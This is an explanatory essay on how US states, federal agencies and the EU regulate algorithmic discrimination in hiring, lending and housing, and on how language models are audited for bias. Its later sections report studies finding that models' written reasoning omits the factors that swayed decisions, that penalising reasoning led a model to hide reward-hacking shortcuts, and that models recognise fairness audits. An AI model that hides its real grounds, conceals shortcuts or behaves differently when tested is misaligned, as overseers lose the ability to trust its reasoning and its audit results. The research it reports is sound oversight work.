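Colorado has replaced an earlier law aimed at preventing algorithmic discrimination with one based on notice and review. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, in employment, housing, lending, insurance, education, health care and public benefits. It covers a tool that "materially influences" the decision, meaning that the tool's output affects the outcome and is more than a trivial factor.

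The deployer must give notice before it uses the tool, though a prominent public posting is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe in plain language what it decided and what role the tool played. It must also tell them how to find out the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used. They can then ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". They can't demand that the deployer correct a prediction or score.

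The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, and must look at the available primary evidence rather than simply default to the tool's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the "principal factors" behind the output, but the statute doesn't give the applicant the same information. She may learn that a tool used her address history, obtained from a data broker, without learning that the history was why she lost the flat. Federal law requires a lender to tell her more than this. In *Making review rights usable*, Contestability's comment on the draft rules, the graduate student Kerry Thornhill objected that people can't use a right to review unless they can identify the grounds of the decision.

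The attorney general had to write rules to fill in the details. A draft in August would have made employers explain how AI influenced a decision, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins (2026). The state has adopted final rules that specify when a company may decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

Enforcement may be light at first. Only the attorney general can bring a case under the new law, and until 2030 must usually give the firm 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible. The attorney general's office has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while firms adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw complains that the promise isn't binding and leaves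 businesses unsure what to plan for. By contrast, the privacy group EPIC objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that many likely users of these tools are exempt and that people can't sue over violations of their new rights. People can still sue under existing discrimination law, and complying with the new rules is no defence in those suits.

### What the reasons can prove

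In a disparate treatment case, a stated reason commits the firm to an explanation before it knows that anyone will sue. If the bank's notice gives payment history as the reason and its lawyers later point to something else, the plaintiff can argue that both reasons are pretexts. This argument works better against a manager who invents an excuse than against a scorecard, because the bank in the example could issue one list in March and the other in court a year later, and both would be accurate. A regulator could limit this by making each lender choose a ranking method in advance and keep to it.

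A notice that gives true reasons can also hide a proxy. Suppose that Black applicants in the bank's area rent more often and therefore move more often, and that length of residence predicts default only because it carries information about race. Under the first baseline, the notice lists "length of residence", which sounds harmless. Under the second, the bank can omit it. The Federal Reserve has warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Both would look like ordinary reasons in a notice.

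Even so, reasons are probably most useful to someone who wants to treat proxies as forbidden grounds. If a notice lists a proxy among the inputs, the decision-maker has admitted using it, which Weerts and colleagues think a claimant must prove. A rejected woman whose notice read "attended a women's college" would already have most of her case. The notice helps much less if the model builds the proxy from a combination of inputs, since a list of four inputs can't show how they interact.

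A single notice is almost useless for showing disparate impact, because it doesn't show how the bank treats a group. That would take thousands of notices, matched to estimates of the applicants' race. A regulator or a plaintiff with access to the bank's files could collect and match them, then see which factors account for the most refusals in each group. This would help to identify the particular practice behind a gap between groups.

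Colorado's record-keeping rules may matter more in court than its notice requirements. The statute requires developers to keep version identifiers and change logs for at least three years, and deployers to keep whatever records they need to show compliance. A plaintiff who knows which version of a model was used to reject her can ask for that version. But the statute doesn't expressly require anyone to keep old models in working order, so her expert may know the version number but have no working copy to test.

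### Explaining a rule and justifying it

In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), Selbst and Barocas argue that explanation laws address only the first of two problems. A model is inscrutable if nobody can work out the rules by which it decides, and nonintuitive if people can state the rules but can't see why they make sense. A notice that gives "age of automobile" as the reason for refusing a loan illustrates the second problem. The notice is specific and true, and the applicant understands it, but she still can't tell whether the reason is fair.

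Selbst and Barocas think that people often ask for explanations because they expect to be able to judge a rule once they see it. This works for familiar rules, such as a lender's use of missed payments. But machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns that people wouldn't have guessed, and people can't judge those by intuition. Intuition can also mislead, since people readily invent stories to explain a correlation. If owners of old cars miss more payments, the reason might be that they face repair bills, or that car age stands in for neighbourhood. Both explanations are plausible, but that isn't evidence for either.

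They would ask firms to explain how they made the model as well as how it works. A firm would document why it chose this outcome to predict, which data and alternatives it considered, and what it did when it found a problem. A court could then ask whether those choices were justified. This brings their position somewhat closer to disparate impact law, especially the stricter form that Pauline Kim proposed. A duty to give reasons can supply the facts for that argument, but a court would still need one of the other standards to decide which reasons are good enough.

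### The value of review apart from discrimination

Much of the case for these rights has nothing to do with race or sex. Credit files and background checks contain mistakes, and a white man whom a lender confuses with a bankrupt man of the same name has no discrimination claim. He needs to know which record the lender used and to have someone correct it. Selbst and Barocas also treat explanation as a matter of respect, because a person who understands a decision can plan around it or challenge it.

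Review can also help where the data are correct but incomplete. SafeRent's software gave Mary Louis a low score even though she had paid her rent for 16 years. A reviewer who considered the primary evidence, as Colorado will require, could have approved her for the flat within weeks, without anyone having to prove in a lawsuit that the software disadvantaged Black tenants.

It is doubtful that reviewers will disagree with the software. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that people may follow a computer's recommendation because it seems rational, or because this reduces their own responsibility. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded from research on human behaviour that people mostly can't perform the oversight expected of them. A reviewer who reconsiders one contested file with new evidence from the applicant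 has a better chance of exercising real oversight than an official who approves hundreds of outputs a day. Even so, Colorado's instruction not to "default" to the output will be hard to enforce.

Reviewers who do use their own judgment bring back the individual discretion that makes human decisions hard to challenge. Some groups may also ask for review more often than others. Suppose 40% of the white applicants whom the bank refuses ask for review, but only 20% of the Black applicants do, and a third of the requests succeed. The bank now refuses 26 of every 100 white applicants instead of 30, and 42 of every 100 Black applicants instead of 45. Seven more people have loans that they probably should have had, but the gap in refusal rates has grown from 15 percentage points to 16.

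## Which standard the law applies, and where

Whether the gap in the bank's refusals is unlawful depends on where it operates, what kind of loan it makes and who brings the case. Congress hasn't repealed any disparate impact statute, but since April 2025 federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing that standard. The states disagree about whether to make up for the reduced federal enforcement. The EU still bans both direct and indirect discrimination.

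### What federal agencies have stopped enforcing

The change began on April 23, 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), the order directs all agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority and has the administration reassess pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments that rely on the theory. An executive order directs the executive branch but can't amend a statute, so its effect in each field depends on how much of the disparate impact standard came from Congress and how much from agencies.

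In programs that receive federal money, the disparate impact standard came entirely from agencies. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars discrimination by race, color or national origin in these programs, which include most universities, hospitals and transit systems. The Supreme Court reads the statute as forbidding only intentional discrimination, but for decades agency regulations also banned ways of running a program that had a discriminatory effect. The Department of Justice (2025) deleted that ban from its own regulations on December 10, 2025, reasoning that an agency can't forbid what the statute permits. The Transportation Department announced the same step in June 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *USDOT Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026), and the Education Department followed in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact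 rule* (2026). In March, the Labor Department had sent the White House a rule cutting back its own regulations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Seeks to Alter Bias Shields for Grant Programs* (2026).

Under Title VI, these repeals end the disparate impact standard, because only the agencies could enforce it. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that private plaintiffs could sue over intentional discrimination but not under the disparate impact regulations. Suppose a university uses a model that rejects Black applicants at twice the rate of white applicants. Before the repeals, the Education Department could have investigated the gap and threatened the university's funding. Now an applicant who relies on Title VI has to prove intent.

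A later administration could try to restore the regulations, but it would have a harder time defending them. The Court in *Sandoval* only assumed that they were valid, and since 2024 judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

### What private plaintiffs can still claim

Employment is different because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A rejected applicant must file a charge with the EEOC before she sues, but the agency can't block her lawsuit. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce the standard despite the June 2026 opinion, as National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) stresses.

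A job applicant who claims disparate impact can now expect less help from the EEOC. Its enforcement plan for 2025 to 2029 puts disparate treatment first and shifts attention away from disparate impact, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission of Affirmative Action*. The EEOC can demand an employer's records before any lawsuit, and it can sue on behalf of a whole group without meeting the class-action rules that defeated the women in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*. Losing that help probably matters more for applicants screened by software than for those who take written tests, because applicants often don't know that a model assessed them.

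People can also still sue over disparate impact in housing. The Fair Housing Act covers the sale, rental and financing of homes. Its text doesn't mention disparate impact, but the Supreme Court held in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that the Act allows such claims. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had set out a test for them in a 2013 regulation. In January, HUD (2026) proposed deleting that regulation and leaving the matter to the courts. In August, a supplement from HUD (2026) added the department's Title VI regulations to the proposal, with comments open until October 9. HUD hasn't issued a final rule.

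Deleting the regulation would change less than it seems to. In *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026), Harry Kelly, a lawyer who advises housing providers, expects it to do little to ease their burdens, since they will still have to check their policies for discriminatory effects. Mary Louis sued SafeRent as a private plaintiff, and a tenant in her position could still do so. That tenant would be less likely to get federal help, because HUD now gives priority to claims of intentional discrimination (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*).

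The law is least certain for credit. Since July 21, 2026, the CFPB's Regulation B has no longer recognised disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Act lets borrowers sue, but it has no clause about effects like the one in Title VII, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact. A borrower would have to persuade a judge that the statute itself does, despite the regulation. Someone seeking a mortgage can avoid this problem by suing under the Fair Housing Act. A bank that uses the same model for home and car loans could therefore face a well-established disparate impact claim over the home loans and a doubtful one over the car loans.

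### The EEOC's guidance and the Uniform Guidelines

The EEOC has withdrawn several documents in 2026, but not yet the one that matters most for hiring software. On June 29 it voted to rescind its guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans, effective July 6 (National Law Review, *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidance for Employers*, 2026). In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026).

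The federal hiring guidelines of 1978, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, are still in place. The EEOC planned to finish rescinding their interpretive parts in November, effective January 2027. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep validation records and to keep data that allow analysis by race and sex.

Withdrawing the Guidelines might hurt some of the employers it is meant to help. National Law Review points out that an employer whose test has unequal effects must still prove business necessity, and that the Guidelines gave it an accepted way to do so. Without them, a firm that has validated its model carefully can't be sure that a judge will accept its method. Courts may keep using the Guidelines as a guide to good practice, or they may adopt the much weaker test that the Office of Legal Counsel prefers. Until they choose, a firm that discards its validation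 records may lose its defence.

The agency also wants to abolish the EEO-1, the workforce report that Kim and Eisler would extend to rejected applicants. It estimates that the EEO-1 and related reports take employers 5.2 million hours and cost them about $273 million each year. Abolishing them would leave regulators with less information about outcomes as software makes more of the decisions.

### Colorado's law and its repeal

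In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law against discrimination by AI. Senate Bill 24-205 required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination" in employment, lending, housing and other important decisions. The term meant "unlawful differential treatment or impact" on a protected group, so it covered both standards. Deployers would have had to run a risk management program and assess each system's impact every year, and those that did would have been presumed to have used reasonable care. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law.

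Read literally, the word "unlawful" limited the duty to harms that other statutes already prohibited, so it was less radical than it sounded. It added an obligation to look for those harms in advance. Governor Jared Polis still complained when he signed the bill that it regulated the results of AI use regardless of intent, and he urged legislators to revise it. They couldn't agree on how, and in August 2025 they postponed the start date from February to June 30, 2026.

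The federal government then joined the opposition. An executive order in December 2025 criticised Colorado's law by name and told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block Colorado's law, arguing chiefly that it violated the First Amendment by pressing the company to change its Grok model's output to suit the state's views on fairness. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side and argued that the law violated equal protection, in part because it exempted the use of AI to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination.

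Neither argument applies well to the whole statute. A chatbot's answers may be speech, but it is harder to see what opinion a lender expresses by scoring a loan application. The exemption let firms use group membership for some purposes and not others. That is a serious constitutional problem, but legislators could have deleted the exemption and kept the duty of care. The department's broader objection is that a duty to prevent unequal effects pushes firms to decide by race, which applies equally to ordinary disparate impact law.

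Colorado's legislature repealed the law in May 2026, weeks before it was due to start and before any court had decided these questions. It also passed Senate Bill 26-189, which provides rights to notice and human review from January 2027. Applicants keep whatever claims they had under older discrimination statutes, but the repeal removed firms' duty to assess their systems for discrimination. Those assessments would have produced evidence that applicants can rarely gather themselves.

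### Texas requires intent

Texas applies a disparate treatment standard in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 1, 2026. The Act forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class, and a disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself" to demonstrate that intent. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, and he must first give the firm 60 days to fix the problem. A violation that can't be fixed can cost up to $200,000.

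The phrase "by itself" means a gap can still count as evidence. If a firm's emails showed that its managers were pleased that fewer Black applicants got through, the gap would support the case. The Texas rule resembles the constitutional rule in *Washington v. Davis* but also applies to private firms.

Texas employers still have to consider outcomes, because the Act's limit applies only to the new AI offence. Chapter 21 of the Texas Labor Code, the state's general employment discrimination law, has its own disparate impact provision, modelled on Title VII, and the AI Act doesn't repeal it. Applicants can sue under both Chapter 21 and Title VII. In employment, the Act mainly gives the attorney general a new penalty for conduct that was already unlawful.

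### Illinois, New Jersey and California

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in effect since January 1, 2026, prohibits employers from using AI that "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination". The Justice Department had deleted almost the same phrase from its Title VI regulations three weeks earlier. The Illinois amendment covers recruitment and hiring as well as the treatment of existing staff, and it requires employers to tell people when they use AI for these decisions.

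The Illinois amendment doesn't mention business necessity, so judges will have to decide whether that usual defence applies. It also bans the use of ZIP codes "as a proxy" for a protected class, which writes one instance of the third position into law. An employer that uses ZIP codes to calculate commuting distance might argue that it cares only about the commute. Whether that argument succeeds depends on whether "as a proxy" refers to the employer's purpose or to what makes the input useful to the model, which the wording leaves unclear.

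New Jersey strengthened its general anti-discrimination law instead of writing a separate one for AI. In December 2025 the state's Division on Civil Rights adopted disparate impact rules under the Law Against Discrimination, covering employment, housing, lending and places open to the public. The rules expressly cover automated tools. A practice with unequal effects is lawful only if it is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest and no less discriminatory alternative would serve that interest. People can complain to the Division or go straight to court.

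California's Civil Rights Council did something similar for employment, with regulations in force since October 1, 2025. They apply the state's existing ban on discrimination to "automated-decision systems" and define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one. Employers must keep the data from these systems for four years. The regulations also make testing for bias relevant to a claim or a defence, and a court may consider how good and recent the tests were and what the employer did about the results. This gives employers a reason to test, whereas the Texas Act gives little reason to a firm worried about unintended disparities.

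The federal government may try to override state disparate impact laws. Executive Order 14281 told the attorney general to determine whether federal law preempts them, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive order targets disparate impact liability*. This would be difficult in employment, because Title VII preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids. The government would have to show that a duty to avoid unjustified gaps between groups amounts to a duty to discriminate. For now, employers in several states face what Epstein Becker Green calls a "regulatory patchwork". Those that use one model everywhere will probably have to design it for the strictest state.

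### The European Union

EU law still forbids both direct and indirect discrimination, and no comparable campaign has weakened either ban. The directives, which member states must write into their own law, protect some groups in more settings than others. The ban on racial discrimination covers work, education, social benefits, and goods and services, including housing. The ban on sex discrimination covers work and most goods and services. For age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, the directives cover only work, so a lender whose model rejects older borrowers doesn't break them, although it may break national law.

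The AI Act adds duties to these rules without changing what counts as discrimination. Since February 2025 it has banned a few uses, such as software that infers workers' emotions for anything other than medical or safety purposes. The postponed duties for high-risk systems start on December 2, 2027. Developers will then have to examine their training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Deployers will have to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it.

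The postponement affects applicants' access to evidence more than their rights. A rejected applicant in Lisbon or Warsaw can already sue, but for another year the Act does not require the employer's supplier to produce the documents that would help her.

### The law in December 2026

| Law | Decisions covered | Standard | Who can sue or enforce | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII (US) | Employment | Disparate treatment and disparate impact | Applicants, workers and federal agencies | In force, but federal agencies have turned away from disparate impact |
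| Fair Housing Act (US) | Sale, rental and financing of homes | Both | Individuals and federal agencies | In force; HUD's proposal to delete its disparate impact rule is pending |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | Credit | Disparate treatment; disparate impact uncertain | Borrowers and federal agencies | Regulation B has excluded disparate impact since July 21, 2026 |
| Title VI (US) | Programs with federal funding | Disparate treatment; disparate impact only through agency rules | Individuals for treatment; agencies for both | Justice, Transportation and Education have dropped disparate impact; HUD proposes to |
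| Colorado SB 26-189 | Employment, lending, housing and other important decisions | Notice, correction and review | Attorney general | Applies from January 1, 2027 |
| Texas AI Act | Development and use of AI systems | Intent | Attorney general | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, AI amendment | Employment | Discriminatory effect; ban on ZIP codes as a proxy | Individuals and the state | In force since January 1, 2026 |
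| New Jersey Law Against Discrimination | Employment, housing, lending and public places | Both | Individuals and the state | Disparate impact rules in force since December 2025 |
| California employment regulations | Employment | Both | Individuals and the state | In force since October 1, 2025 |
| EU equality directives | Work for all listed traits; other fields for race and sex | Direct and indirect discrimination | Individuals, under national law | In force |
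| EU AI Act | Listed high-risk uses, including hiring and credit | Duties on data, oversight and records | National authorities | Bans in force; high-risk duties from December 2, 2027 |

### One hiring model in three places

Suppose the call-centre company uses its model in Texas, New Jersey and an EU country. Nobody at the company wanted a racial disparity, but the model passes 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, mainly because it marks down applicants with long commutes.

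In Texas, the attorney general has no case under the state's AI Act because he can show a gap in outcomes between groups but has no evidence of intent. A rejected applicant can still bring a disparate impact claim under Title VII or the state's labor code. She would need to discover that the model exists, find a lawyer and obtain the company's data, and public bodies are unlikely to help her. The company still faces legal risk, but that risk depends almost entirely on whether a rejected applicant takes these steps.

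In New Jersey she has the same federal claim and a stronger state claim. The Division on Civil Rights can investigate on her behalf. The company would have to show that penalising long commutes is necessary for a substantial interest, which would be hard if its current employees with long commutes stay in the job nearly as long as the others. It could also lose if a version of the model that ignores commuting distance predicts about as well.

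In the EU country, the applicant would claim indirect discrimination. Once she presented facts that suggest discrimination, the company would have to disprove it by showing that its use of distance is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. She may struggle to present those facts. Many European employers don't record their applicants' race, partly because data protection law restricts it, so the figures of 60% and 40% might not exist. European law doesn't require statistics, but without them she would need another way to show that the model puts Black applicants at a particular disadvantage.

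Suppose the company switches to a language model that gives lower ratings to CVs with names more common among Black applicants, again without anyone intending it. The Texas AI Act still doesn't apply. In both states the applicant could claim disparate impact under Title VII, and disparate treatment too if judges require only causation. In the EU she could claim direct discrimination if she can link the lower ratings to ethnic origin.

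## What tests can show about an AI's grounds

If an applicant suspects that a language model rated her lower because of her race, someone has to find out what led the model to that rating. Claims about proxies or causation depend on this, as does a duty to give accurate reasons, but a disparate impact claim mostly does not. Investigators can look for a model's grounds in the reasoning it writes, the decisions it makes when someone changes one trait in a file, and the calculations inside it.

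### What the model writes

The chain of thought is the easiest evidence to use because the employer may already have it on file and a lawyer can read it without an expert. But it may leave out something important (see Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, 2025).

There is good reason to trust a model's written reasoning on some tasks. If a problem is too hard for a model to solve without writing out the intermediate steps, those steps must contain much of what leads to the answer. But a model can screen a CV without writing any steps, and it can produce a plausible justification for either a yes or a no. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, suggest that in tasks like this the written reasoning may entirely omit what influenced the decision.

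They gave models real résumés under names that suggest different races and sexes. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet recommended Black candidates and women for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often than white candidates and men. Changing the name changed the decision for 63 résumés, and the model's reasoning about them never acknowledged race or sex. Keyword searches and a review by another model found no mention of race or sex in the justifications of three other models that had also produced gaps.

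Training can make written reasoning even less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of earning a reward without doing the task properly) also applied to the model's reasoning. Words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these figures and adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model, is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning than any current model.

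Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this result as an example of why. The run didn't involve hiring, but a developer embarrassed by a hiring model that mentions race might penalise every mention. The result suggests that the model could then stop mentioning race but still use it in its decisions.

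### Changing one trait in the file

A counterfactual test uses only the model's decisions, not its explanation of them. Economists first used the method on human employers. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that applicants with names common among white Americans got 50% more callbacks than equally qualified applicants with names common among Black Americans, according to Kitahara and Yamaguchi's *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). An expert can submit thousands of applications to a language model and read the decisions the same day.

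This test is close to the but-for test in *Bostock*, and its result depends just as much on which facts are held fixed. For example, a model could ignore a change of name and still mark people down for attending a historically Black college.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) combines counterfactual tests with a check on the model's written reasoning. It calls a factor an unverbalized bias if changing only that factor moves decisions one way significantly more often than the other, and the model cites the factor as a reason in no more than 30% of the changed decisions. Merely repeating a fact from the file doesn't count as citing it, but dismissing the fact as irrelevant does. The paper uses "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions, whether or not it is unfair.

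The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, on 1,336 résumés for a software engineering job, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. A language model, rather than the researchers, read 30 files for each task and suggested factors that might sway a decision. It then wrote two versions of each file, one that emphasised the factor and one that removed it. Another model checked that the edits hadn't changed anything else, and this check eliminated 42% of the suggested factors. Testing many factors produces false positives, so the researchers required stronger evidence for each factor as the number of factors grew.

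In one of the loan tests, the two versions of each application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from the majority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, the model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one response, and in the other it wrote that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

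Anyone who read only the refusal would have found it reasonable, because the applicant did have that much debt. To prove pretext, she would need the second file to show that the model approved someone else with the same debt.

The method seems to work reasonably well. In a test, the researchers instructed one model to favour or disfavour certain factors, either openly or without mentioning them in its reasoning. The method found 34 of the 40 hidden preferences and correctly set aside all 40 open ones. However, it can only find factors that a language model has suggested, and it misses cases where the reasoning mentions a proxy, such as an activity popular with one group, instead of the group itself.

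### When the reasoning does mention race

Models differ greatly in how much they write about race and sex. Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. In its reasoning about a candidate called Shanice, Grok wrote that she was probably from an underrepresented minority, judging by her name. It sometimes cited a university applicant's background as an advantage that "adds diversity value", but in loan decisions it noted such facts and called them irrelevant.

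The remark "adds diversity value" in an admitted student's file doesn't prove that race changed the decision, though a rejected white applicant would welcome it as evidence. Arcuschin and colleagues found 30 unverbalized biases in the six models other than Grok. For 17 of these, Grok's decisions showed no significant effect. So although Grok wrote the most about race and sex, it was not obviously the model they influenced most. An auditor who relied on the reasoning alone might have singled it out.

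A model's written reasoning is still worth reading, because experts can use the stated reasons to decide what to test. But the absence of a factor from the reasoning is weak evidence that it had no effect. For example, an employer that finds no racial terms in a year of its model's reasoning has learned very little about whether race affected the decisions.

### Which groups the effects favour

In the hiring task, Arcuschin and colleagues found unverbalized effects of sex in five of the seven models and of race in five. All of these effects favoured women or applicants with names common among Black Americans, mostly by 3 to 5 points. In the loan and university admissions tasks, every such effect of sex favoured women and every such effect of race or ethnicity favoured a minority. People usually worry about bias against women and minorities, but Title VII also protects men and white applicants.

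The researchers also found factors that are harder to classify. In hiring, the model QwQ-32B favored candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't require it. Three models approved loans 2 to 5 percentage points more often for applicants described as proficient in English. Someone might defend using English proficiency as a sign of stable employment, or attack it as a proxy for national origin. The test shows that the factor affects the model's decisions, but not why.

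Other studies suggest that an employer shouldn't assume a model's bias will run in a particular direction. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, had five models score Japanese-style résumés from 1 to 10. Candidates with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average than identical candidates with men's names, even though women hold only about 11% of managerial positions in Japan. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested older models, such as GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2. These were also more likely to hire women, but most of them recommended lower salaries for women, which an audit of hiring decisions alone would have missed.

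The wording of a job advert may also affect candidates' scores. Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested six small models that anyone can download and run. Adverts with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the scores of female candidates, and words such as "collaborative" partly reversed this. Adverts that asked for a "seamless cultural fit" lowered the scores of candidates who weren't white. But the differences in scores came mainly from explicit labels giving the candidate's sex or race, which American CVs seldom include. Kitahara and Yamaguchi also cite the study of more than 360,000 résumés that Kim and Eisler relied on, in which leading models gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women. An audit that combined the two sexes could have missed both effects.

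### From a pattern to one applicant

Suppose the bank has a language model approve or refuse loans, and an expert tests it on 2,500 pairs of files. The files in each pair are identical except that one has a woman's name and the other a man's. The results are as follows:

| | Approved with a man's name | Refused with a man's name |
|---|---|---|
| Approved with a woman's name | 1,500 | 226 |
| Refused with a woman's name | 134 | 640 |

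The decision changes in 360 pairs. Women get 226 approvals that the matching men don't, and men get 134 that the matching women don't. The approval rate for women is therefore higher by 92/2,500, or 3.7 percentage points. McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues also used, checks whether chance could explain such an uneven split. It ignores the pairs with the same decision and calculates

(226 − 134)² / (226 + 134) = 23.5

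If the name made no difference, a value this high would come up only about once in a million tests. So the expert has shown that the name affects the model's decisions. But in 2,140 of the pairs, or 86%, the decision was the same under both names.

Suppose a man whom the bank refused wants to know whether it did so because of his sex. The model refused 866 files with a man's name, and it still refused 640 of them when the name was a woman's. The name might have made the difference in the other 226, or 26%.

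The true figure may be lower, because a model that samples its answers can reach different decisions on the same file. This random variation would change about as many decisions in each direction, so it could account for all 134 changes that favoured men and 134 of the 226 that favoured women. The name would then have changed the decision for only 92 of the refused men, or 11%. On either figure, the man would probably have been refused anyway, even though the model almost certainly favours women. The expert could narrow the range by submitting each file twice without changes and counting how often the decision differs.

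A refused woman might also have a claim, even if the model favours women on average. If the 134 changes that favoured men weren't random, then 134 of the 774 refused women were turned down because they had a woman's name.

Testing the man's own file would be better, if the bank has kept it along with the same model and instructions. Suppose the expert runs the file thousands of times, and the model approves it in 70% of runs with a woman's name and 55% with his own. His sex clearly reduced his chances. But the bank ran the model only once, and he would have had a 55% chance of getting the loan if it had run the same file again under his own name. The but-for test requires a yes-or-no answer, while even the best experiment can give only probabilities, and how a court should treat those is a legal question.

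### A null result from newer models

Developers replace their models often, so a result from 2025 may not hold for the models firms use now. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The requests contained job applications, credit applications or descriptions of emergency patients, with names that suggested each person's race and sex. Depending on the request, the model rated a file from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four files.

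The researchers planned 36 comparisons. In each field and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian people with white people, and women with men. None of the differences was significant after a correction for the number of tests. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white applicants was −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.2. Arcuschin and colleagues found effects of 3 to 5 points, which are far outside that range.

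The ratings are slightly less conclusive. Black applicants for jobs and credit scored about 0.05 points higher than white applicants on the five-point scale. Both differences were in the same direction as in the earlier studies and would have been significant without the correction. The rankings are less precise. In hiring, additional tests ruled out a penalty for Black applicants of more than about 0.05 of a place. The study couldn't reliably detect effects smaller than 0.13 of a place in lending or 0.23 of a place in medical triage.

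Candidates listed first gained 0.11 of a place in the rankings, about twice the largest effect of any demographic trait the researchers measured, although the data are too imprecise to be sure that the effect of list position was larger. Favouring whoever comes first is arbitrary but isn't discrimination by itself. It could disadvantage an ethnic group, however, if an employer lists candidates alphabetically and surnames in that group tend to start with later letters.

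### Models that recognise an audit

A language model may also be able to detect a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models one file under four names, one for each racial group, the models ranked all four equally every time. In a separate session, the researchers showed each model the request it had received earlier and asked what it had been for. Answering in their own words, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They always chose that answer when it was one of several options.

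As a check, the researchers also showed the models four files that were identical except for a hobby or a neighbourhood. The models ranked these equally every time too, and described them as a fairness test just as often, so neither response is evidence that they were hiding a preference. Files this similar give a model no basis for ranking, so equal ranks don't show how it would treat real applicants.

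The researchers therefore disguised the test by giving the four candidates different qualifications and balancing names and qualifications across many lists. When asked an open question, the models described only 2% of these lists as fairness tests. When fairness was one of the options offered, they chose it for 70% of the disguised lists, but also for 74% of lists with no racial comparison, so offering the option was itself prompting the answer. An employer that wants to know how its system treats people should use disguised tests and be sceptical of a perfect score on an obvious one.

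Such tests are also easy to get wrong. In a side experiment, rewording the instructions seemed to make the models rate Black applicants 0.32 points lower than white ones. The researchers then found that their schedule had put Black names on weaker applications. When they compared ratings of the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01. Without that check, an expert witness could have wrongly testified that the models discriminated severely.

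### Why the results differ

The newer models may be fairer, but nobody has shown this by running the same test on both generations. The two studies differ in several other ways, and any of them could explain the results.

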